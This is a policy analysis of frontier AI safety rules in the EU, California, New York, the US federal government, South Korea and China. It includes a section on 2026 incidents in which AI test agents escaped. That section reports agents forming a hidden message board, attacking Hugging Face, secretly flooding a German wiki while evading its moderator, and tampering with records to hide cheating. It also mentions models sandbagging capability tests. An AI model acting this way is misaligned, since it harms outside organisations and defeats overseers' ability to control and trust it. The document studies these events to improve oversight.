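Companies complained early about the cost, and the guidelines of July 2025 were partly a response, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Virkkunen replied that "AI stakeholders" had helped to design the Code and that it suited their needs, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The chapter itself contains better answers, since it lets small companies send less detailed reports and lets any company reuse earlier assessments that are still valid. For a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, a few weeks of testing is a modest expense, although the delay may matter more.

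Much of the wording is also vague. Tests must be "state-of-the-art" and safeguards "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. That definition would do little to settle a dispute. The drafters chose flexible language because methods change quickly, and they asked the Commission to review the chapter about every two years. Their choice is reasonable, since precise instructions from 2023 would be useless for testing today's agents. But until the Commission or a court has decided some cases, two honest companies can interpret the same duty very differently.

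A related complaint is that companies set their own limits. The Code requires a company to define tiers but does not specify which tier is too dangerous. A model such as GPT-6.2 Astra has probably passed the cyber tier that METR wrote in August 2025. The company would then have to add a higher tier, and it could decide how much higher. METR's section on manipulation opens with a reminder that a measurable tier "should be defined", but defining one is difficult.

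The drafters answer that a company must justify its limits to the AI Office, which sees the full framework and the full reports, except for redactions to the reports required by national security laws. This is more demanding than the Seoul commitments, under which companies also chose their own thresholds but no regulator could test or fine them. It would be better still if the AI Office published a minimum set of tiers based on what it learns from all the reports, because nobody else has the inside information to compare so many companies' methods.

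The most serious doubt is whether the rules cover models that a company has not released. The Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 did so during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because of this exemption. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Companies that signed the Code also promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to models the Act excludes.

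The Commission's case is stronger if the company later sells the model in Europe, because the company must then assess the model's risks, and that assessment should cover how the model behaved during development. If the company uses a model only inside its own laboratories, the law may not apply, even though the model could still escape or be stolen. An international agreement could avoid this gap by applying its safeguards from the start of training.

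Some members of the European Parliament have called the rules inadequate for models such as Mythos, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

### Why 27 states could agree

The Act is officially a law about trade. Its purpose, according to the first article in the copy kept by ETO, is to improve the internal market while protecting health, safety and rights. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, rests on Article 114 of the EU treaty, the usual basis for laws that keep the common market working. Governments can pass such laws by a qualified majority, so no single state has a veto. Whatever they thought of extreme risks, governments also had a reason to want common rules, because 27 different sets of requirements would have made it harder to sell AI across borders.

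Once in force, the Act applied directly in every member state. No member government can opt out of it, whereas the United States opted out of the health amendments. The EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, cancel a fine the Commission wrongly imposed, and rule against a member state that breaks its obligations. States outside the EU have no comparable court that they all accept, and they are unlikely to create one for AI.

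Agreement was also easier for Europe than it would be for the great powers, because few frontier developers are European and most member states were agreeing to regulate other countries' companies. The states that pressed for a higher threshold, France and Germany, do have AI developers to protect. In an agreement between the United States and China, both sides would have such developers.

In this sense, the Act is the best example so far of what Waslekar calls demand-side governance. American companies signed the Code because they want to sell in Europe. However, a developer can still keep its most dangerous model out of the EU and release it elsewhere.

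### What other countries could adopt

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein already take part in the common market without being EU members, under rules on which they have no vote, an arrangement few other countries would accept. The Commission's enforcement rules and the 2026 amendments both carry the label "Text with EEA relevance", which marks laws meant to extend to those three countries.

Mutual recognition requires less, since one government accepts another's tests in place of its own even if their laws differ. The EU has such agreements for some manufactured goods, so a laboratory in Japan, for instance, can check a product against European requirements before it is exported. A similar agreement for AI could let the AI Office accept the British institute's tests of a model's hacking ability.

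The Code already leaves some room for this. Signatories may rely on international standards where these cover the same ground, and when they identify risks, they must consider information from the international network of institutes if the AI Office endorses it. The definition of an independent evaluator does not exclude a foreign government body. A country without its own AI law could ask companies for the same model report they send to Brussels. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the chapter might become a minimum standard that shapes expectations well beyond Europe.

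Governments can accept the same test result and still make different decisions. Suppose the British institute finds that a model solves 44% of the eight-hour hacking problems. The AI Office could accept that figure and demand safeguards, while another government could accept it and demand none. Sharing the result would save the developer a second round of tests and give both the same facts, but minimum safeguards would also require agreement on what to do at each tier.

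Even sharing results requires common methods, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes found when their scores for the same model differed. A recognition agreement would have to specify details such as the instructions a model receives. The Code's requirements on testers' skill, time and access would be a reasonable starting point. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because EU law restricts what the AI Office may pass on from a company's report. Other governments might have to get the report from the company itself. The drafters wanted the office to work closely with other jurisdictions, but within the limits set by trade secrets and security.

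The first agreements are most likely to be between institutes that have already repeated one another's tests, because other countries would have to accept the results without having checked them.

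## Rules in the United States, China and South Korea compared

EU states could agree on one law partly because they share a market and a court. The United States, China and South Korea share neither, but the Forbes article that GCSP republished argues that they are converging on the same few dangers, a similar compute threshold and the same testing and reporting practices. The documents it cites differ greatly in legal force. California and South Korea have laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The US federal government has a voluntary testing scheme and promises from six companies. China's two main texts on extreme risk are guidance from a standards committee and a framework from one laboratory and its partner.

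### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American law on frontier AI safety, took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin (2025), a law firm. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

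- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law is broad in that its threshold is fifty deaths, whereas Chin sets the threshold for a catastrophe at several million. But it leaves out manipulation, one of the Global Compact's four dangers, and it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts largely on its own. The definition would seem to exclude an attack on a hospital in which a gang directed the model step by step.

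The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The law sets no danger thresholds of its own, and a company could apparently meet the requirement on outside evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses them.

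California law also requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, including its own thresholds, which was only a promise under the Seoul commitments. One loophole is that a company has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In this respect it goes further than the EU's Act, which exempts research on models before they reach the market. An international agreement should include the same reporting duty.

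*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the law. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait, so California lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later rules. Singer and colleagues think the state still needs stronger independent testing and fuller reports of serious incidents. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more critical. It argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. This criticism is mostly fair. Officials can also use the quarterly summaries, but the companies write them, and California has nothing like the European Commission's power to demand a model's weights and test it.

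New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it much closer to California's law. Its definition of catastrophic risk copies California's almost word for word. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Singer and colleagues.

New York adds a dedicated office within its financial regulator. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement with this office naming its owners and contacts, and paid a share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement does not have to include any test results. The Act covers any covered model that operates even partly in New York, so in principle it applies to a large Chinese company whose open-weight model runs on a server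 there.

The fines are small. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum is 3% of yearly sales, which would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in sales, or 200 times New York's maximum for a later violation.

California and New York can both avoid duplicating federal rules on incident reporting. If a federal law or guidance document is at least about as strict as the state's own rules, the state can designate it, and a company that follows it has met the state's requirement. New York must still receive a copy of each report. Countries could recognise one another's reporting rules in the same way. California must review its definition of a frontier model every year and consider the thresholds in international standards, so it already has a procedure for considering an internationally agreed threshold.

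### The federal order and the White House Accord

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instructs federal agencies and places no duties on AI companies. Agencies must create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order sets no compute threshold and does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

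A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which the two choose together. These partners could include companies that run critical infrastructure, which would have time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool. The first draft proposed 90 days, but the White House postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

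Other governments would struggle to adapt the order, which the Forbes article calls a template for them, because the test is secret and the detailed scheme was not published when the government completed it in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported this in September. A coalition letter published by ARI (2026) asked the president to release the scheme. There are good reasons to keep some hacking tests secret, since a published test can help attackers or end up in a model's training data. But another country cannot rely on an American result without knowing what the test measured and what score counts as dangerous.

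Six companies made a separate set of promises on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. "Super intelligence" here simply means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks each company for four layers of control:

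1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

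The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

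Trump called the accord morally binding. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation. The auditors report to the company's board, so a government may never learn what they found. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

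State law could make some of these promises enforceable, because a company must keep any accord promise it writes into its California framework. California also requires the framework to explain how the company incorporates industry best practices, and the accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish such practices.

Microsoft did not sign the accord and now wants much stricter rules. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 would set a compute threshold comparable to California's, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that it would also temporarily override some state AI laws. Some later proposals would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December, but Congress could still suspend California's rules after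 a foreign government had come to rely on them.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Framework Act has been in force since January 2026. Most of it covers ordinary AI, for example by requiring labels on AI-generated content and regulating systems used in health care or hiring. Article 32 requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. According to the Forbes article, the government decides which systems qualify by considering training compute, capability and effect on society together, with roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as the reference point for compute.

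The Korean law binds developers and uses about the same threshold as California's. But Article 32 refers to risks in general and does not single out weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

TC260, the Chinese national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, updated its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework is guidance, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Its long list of risks includes AI helping with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI escaping human control, alongside discrimination and other everyday harms. According to the Forbes article, the framework has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ FLOP. This claim needs some caution because the article leaves out a condition of California's law, which requires companies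 to report the theft of model weights and losses of control only if someone dies or is injured.

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published their own framework in July 2025. It comes closest to the Compact in substance. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and requires tests for these dangers before release. Its thresholds are "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which a model must not cross. No Chinese law requires other developers, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, to adopt it.

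China does require checks before release, but mostly not for extreme risks. Since 2023, companies offering public chatbots that could influence opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The government can hold back a model, but the assessments focus on what a chatbot tells people, particularly political content the government considers subversive. The American government tests for dangerous abilities but cannot require companies to give it access to their models. If Beijing wanted to require tests for extreme risks, it could probably add them to its existing procedure.

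### How to estimate training compute

Most of these rules depend partly on a compute threshold. A common formula gives a good estimate of how much compute a developer used:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each usually a short word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more operations. Many models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the formula counts only these active ones.

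Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk. It is 36% of the 10²⁶ threshold used by California and New York. A model of the same size would reach that threshold if it were trained on about 83 trillion tokens.

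An outsider who does not know the number of parameters or tokens can estimate compute from the hardware. This training run would take about six weeks on 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second. A government that knows how many chips a data centre has, and how long they were busy, can check roughly whether a developer's compute figure is plausible. To check a claim about the model's capabilities, it would need access to the model.

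### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

Compute thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve and as developers use more compute after the initial training, especially on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. California and New York count this later compute. If the developer of the example model used another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.06 × 10²⁶ and the model would become a frontier model under both laws. The laws do not specify whether to count the compute used on failed practice attempts, which could be a large share of the total. They also seem to exempt a small company that modifies someone else's frontier model, because a frontier developer must have used the threshold amount of compute itself. A company that removed the safeguards from a large open-weight model might therefore have no duties under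 either law.

None of the thresholds counts the compute people spend when they use a model. Running the example model takes about 2 operations per active parameter, or 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, for each token. Suppose an attacker has it attempt a break-in 1,000 times, using a million tokens each time. That takes 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/90,000 of the training compute. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

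1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

So a model that looks harmless in a single test can be dangerous to anyone willing to pay for many attempts.

Distillation weakens the thresholds further. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Training a student with 20 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a seventeenth of the EU's threshold. When someone modifies an existing model, the American state laws count the compute used to train the original model, but a student trained from scratch appears to be a new model, so the teacher's compute would not count.

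Capability tests avoid these problems by measuring what a model can do, however its developer built it. Testers can also give a model many attempts, as an attacker would. But they can't run a test until the model exists, and the model may underperform on purpose. California tells the officials who review its definition to prefer simple rules that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A compute threshold meets all three criteria much better than a capability test does.

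An agreement therefore probably needs both compute and capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues propose using compute to identify the models that deserve scrutiny and capability to decide the safeguards. That works only if the compute threshold is low enough to include distilled models. One option is to run a short, cheap set of tests on every new model above, say, 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and full assessments only on those that do well.

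### What the rules have in common

| | EU | California and New York | US executive order | White House Accord | South Korea | TC260 (China) | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Law, with a voluntary code | State laws | Order to agencies; voluntary for companies | Promise by six companies | Law | Guidance | Voluntary framework |
| **Extreme harm** | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause | Advanced hacking ability | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; unintended hacking | Risks in general | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, among many others | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, loss of control |
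| **Models covered** | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties only for large companies | Those the NSA selects using a secret test | The signatories' frontier models | About 10²⁶ FLOP, plus capability and effect on society | Advanced tier reportedly near 10²⁶ FLOP | Frontier general-purpose models |
| **Safeguards** | Assess and reduce risks, protect weights, report incidents | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | None required; up to 30 days' early access | Internal controls, safety team, outside auditor, board committee | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | Recommended tests and controls | Tests before release; limits at red lines |

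Every column includes some way of assessing what a model can do or what risks it poses, though the American order makes this voluntary for companies. Almost all the texts list cyberattacks, and most list biological or chemical weapons and some form of loss of control. Far fewer list manipulation, and the American texts leave it out. The texts, including those from Chinese and American institutions, largely agree on which dangers to look for, but they agree much less on which models to examine and what to do with the results.

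Suppose the example model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, can break into hospital networks when a person directs it. The EU's special rules would apply, but the model is below the threshold for California's and New York's rules, and it would probably escape Article 32 in South Korea for the same reason. The American government might designate it, but only if the developer offered it for testing. The accord would cover it if one of the six signatories made it. In China, following the TC260 guidance would be voluntary. All of these governments might call the model dangerous, but in most of these places its developer could still release it without showing officials the test results.

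None of the binding texts specifies a test result that must stop a release. The EU requires a company to decide whether its risks are acceptable, and the Commission can restrict a model later. California and New York enforce whatever limit the company wrote for itself. Only the Shanghai framework sets red lines, and it is voluntary. Minimum safeguards in a light-touch agreement would have to include at least a few test results that stop a release, such as a finding that a model can guide an untrained person through every step of making a nerve agent.

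Military AI is also largely exempt. The EU and South Korean laws exclude systems used only for defence, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. These exemptions make the rules easier to pass and would make a treaty easier to sign, but a model built for military hacking can escape as easily as a commercial one.

The American state laws also do not require anyone to warn another country. California may share incident reports with its legislature, governor and state agencies and with the federal government, but its law lists no foreign recipients. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign regulator, but it has no duty to do so even if a model has escaped to servers abroad.

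## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

The reporting rules had their first real test in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Neither company reported any injuries, so the incidents were far less serious than an extreme risk. But the incidents involved cyberattacks and some loss of control, and the companies published enough dates to show who knew what and when.

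### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a difficult hacking test in a closed environment and went looking for the answers elsewhere. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship, played a smaller part. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had set up a hidden message board. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of them found it and 700 joined the attack.

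Hugging Face noticed the attack first, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's security staff received an alert about their own systems on 19 July. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen login details and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. A week later, it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

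There had been signs of trouble for almost two months. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the hacking test and decided it could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired it, and hacking tests resumed two days later. The leaders handling the problem did not yet understand what the message board meant.

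OpenAI was slower to disclose another case. On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI agents had also used a German site, a small wiki for programmers, as a message board, and that the company had known for weeks. Agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months while evading the wiki's moderator, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the report appeared.

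### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but this was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm.

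In the most serious case, the model took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model put harmful software online, and the software ran on 15 real systems. The oldest of the three models involved carried on after identifying its target as real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing strong conclusions from three cases.

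Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the incidents, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July. Meta disclosed similar breakouts at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Whether anyone had to report

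| Rule | Deadline | Was a report due? | Who receives it | Must a government warn another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Probably, unless the research exemption applies | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, according to state officials | Office of Emergency Services (for the 24-hour rule, an appropriate authority) | No |
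| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | No, because the law starts in January 2027 | Office within the financial regulator | No |
| China, general rules on cyber incidents | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other networks | Apparently not, since neither company named a Chinese victim | Internet regulator, or sector authorities and police | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's Code, and its five-day reporting limit fits these events best. According to Foo (2026), Commission officials said both companies informed them before going public. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and published a day later, well within the limit. Anthropic's five days ran out on 29 July at the latest, and it published on 30 July. It may have met the deadline or missed it by a day, depending on when it contacted the Commission.

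The German case looks worse. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026) reported the filing on 7 September. If OpenAI filed only after the press coverage, and if flooding a wiki with posts counts as a serious breach, the filing was several weeks late. The Code does not settle whether such flooding counts.

In California, the deputy director of homeland security at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the four kinds of incident that the state's AI safety law covers. Two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control, count only if someone is hurt, and nobody was. A third, harm from a catastrophic risk, did not occur.

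The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The officials' conclusion is open to challenge here, because the law excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and its technical report describes agents that tampered with records of their own work to hide their cheating. The state would still have had to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk, which is hard to show. New York's amended law is close enough to California's that a similar attack in 2027 might also go unreported there.

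China's reporting deadlines, in force since November 2025, are the shortest, but they apply to cyber incidents in general. An operator's duty to report depends on the damage, such as how many people's data leaked. A Chinese laboratory whose agents escaped but did little harm might therefore have no duty to tell anyone.

None of these rules required one government to warn another. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, comes closest. Companies in important sectors must give their national authorities an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The authorities must then inform other affected member states where appropriate. But the victim must report the incident first, and two of Anthropic's victims did not know that anything had happened. The directive also covers only EU members. The American government had no duty to tell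 Germany about the wiki, and may not have known about it.

### The European inquiries and the research exemption

The AI Office's requests for information became public in October, nearly three months after OpenAI's disclosure. Constantin reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, so it still lacked a full answer to that question. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, Stanciuc reports.

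A European association of small technology companies complained in July that Europe's response had been "silence" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That was a little harsh, since the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August. It is a fairer description of the ten weeks after that, at least as far as the public could tell.

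The companies' best defence is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. This defence should work well for OpenAI's internal model, which was never for sale. It is weaker for models that were already on the market when they did the damage, which probably include GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission would have to check the dates for Anthropic's models.

The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and neither company planned one, although the agents did reach the real world. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers that they must comply with the Act's other rules if the exceptions do not cover their work. That would give companies that test dangerous models an incentive to keep the tests properly sealed.

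A strict reading could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because they would expect a fine for whatever they found. Anthropic discovered its incidents by looking for them. The Commission could reduce this risk by treating prompt disclosure leniently and concealment severely. OpenAI's handling of the German website would then matter more than its handling of Hugging Face, although the attack on Hugging Face did far more damage.

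### What a working system would need

The companies and officials had no common way to describe how serious these events were. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and the German case a misalignment incident. Anthropic regarded its own cases as closer to an operational failure. California considered the Hugging Face attack to be below the threshold.

The nuclear event scale rates events on harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radioactive material inside the plant, and failure of safety measures, and the worst of the three determines the rating. An AI scale could do the same with harm to outsiders, loss of control over the model, and failed safeguards. The takeover of OpenAI's internal service would then score low for harm but high for failed safeguards, so it would still get a serious rating. The scale could also rate a model that copies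 itself abroad and then does little, for loss of control.

A scale of this kind would cover near misses, which matter because most reporting deadlines start only when someone discovers an incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so a 72-hour limit would have changed nothing. But if OpenAI had been required to report the takeover it found on 5 July within 72 hours, the report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An official could then have asked why the hacking tests had resumed. The report might still not have prevented the attack, because the people writing it had missed the importance of the message board and might have left it out.

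Reports of too many near misses would overwhelm the people who read them. Singer and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices that will shape California's system for years. Anthropic's review suggests that a narrow reporting requirement could work. Developers would have to report every case in which an agent crossed a boundary meant to separate it from real systems, but not ordinary cheating on tests. Only 6 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, ended in a real break-in, though the number that reached the internet without attacking anyone may be higher.

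Companies will report more if they can do so in confidence. California already exempts incident reports from public records requests, and its emergency office will publish a summary from 2027, according to CalMatters (2025). Aviation goes further by protecting the people who report. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names. An AI scheme could offer similar protection for near misses, but confidentiality should never stop victims from being told. The wiki's moderator, for example, needed to know who was making thousands of edits, regardless of what OpenAI told the public.

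Each state also needs a named contact who can receive a warning at any hour. Most countries have a computer emergency response team that could do this. Thailand's team, ThaiCERT, published a summary of OpenAI's public disclosures about its incident on 31 July, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). With a network of contacts, ThaiCERT could have received the same facts earlier, along with signs to look for on Thai networks. A contact in the right country might also have helped Anthropic reach its third victim. A bilateral channel between the United States and China would leave out countries such as Thailand and Germany.

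The contacts then need agreed steps to follow. OpenAI has adopted some for its own staff, who should respond to the most severe kind of alert by pausing the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Governments will be slower, but they could agree on what must happen in the first day. The developer would stop the agents and preserve its records. Its government would tell the contacts in affected countries what to look for, and those contacts would find and warn the victims.

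An independent investigation should follow, on terms the company does not set. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study its agents' behaviour, but only from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. As a result, the public still does not know exactly who at OpenAI understood the May warning signs, or when.

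### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Chatham House argues that rapid progress on global rules may have to wait for a crisis. After July, some governments moved quickly at home. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company lacked safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the vetoed bill, but it now wants California to strengthen SB 53.

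The federal response was weaker. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* mentions a summer report that the White House might consider an independent regulator. The voluntary accord followed in September and included a promise to prevent unintended hacking. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

By early December, the incidents had not led to a binding international duty to warn, although leaders cited such events in a joint call that autumn. This fits Chatham House's view but is weak evidence for it, because governments may not have seen the incidents as a crisis. The damage was limited, and the companies repaired most of it themselves. The incidents do suggest that a warning shot, as OpenAI called the attack, changes domestic politics much sooner than it changes relations between states.

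A real crisis would not guarantee agreement either. After COVID-19 began, governments took more than four years to amend the International Health Regulations, and the United States then rejected the changes. Governments acted much faster after Chernobyl, adopting a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the explosion. Sweden had detected the fallout before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, much as Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

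Negotiators could move that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject the year before. They had a text to start from and an organisation to receive the warnings. Proposals such as the Global Compact exist for AI, but governments have not agreed on even voluntary reporting rules. They could draft voluntary rules now and test them on the events of 2026, without waiting for a disaster to prompt binding ones.

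## The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. By early December, neither government appeared to have published any rules for using it.

### From Geneva to New York

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The Americans called the meeting "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

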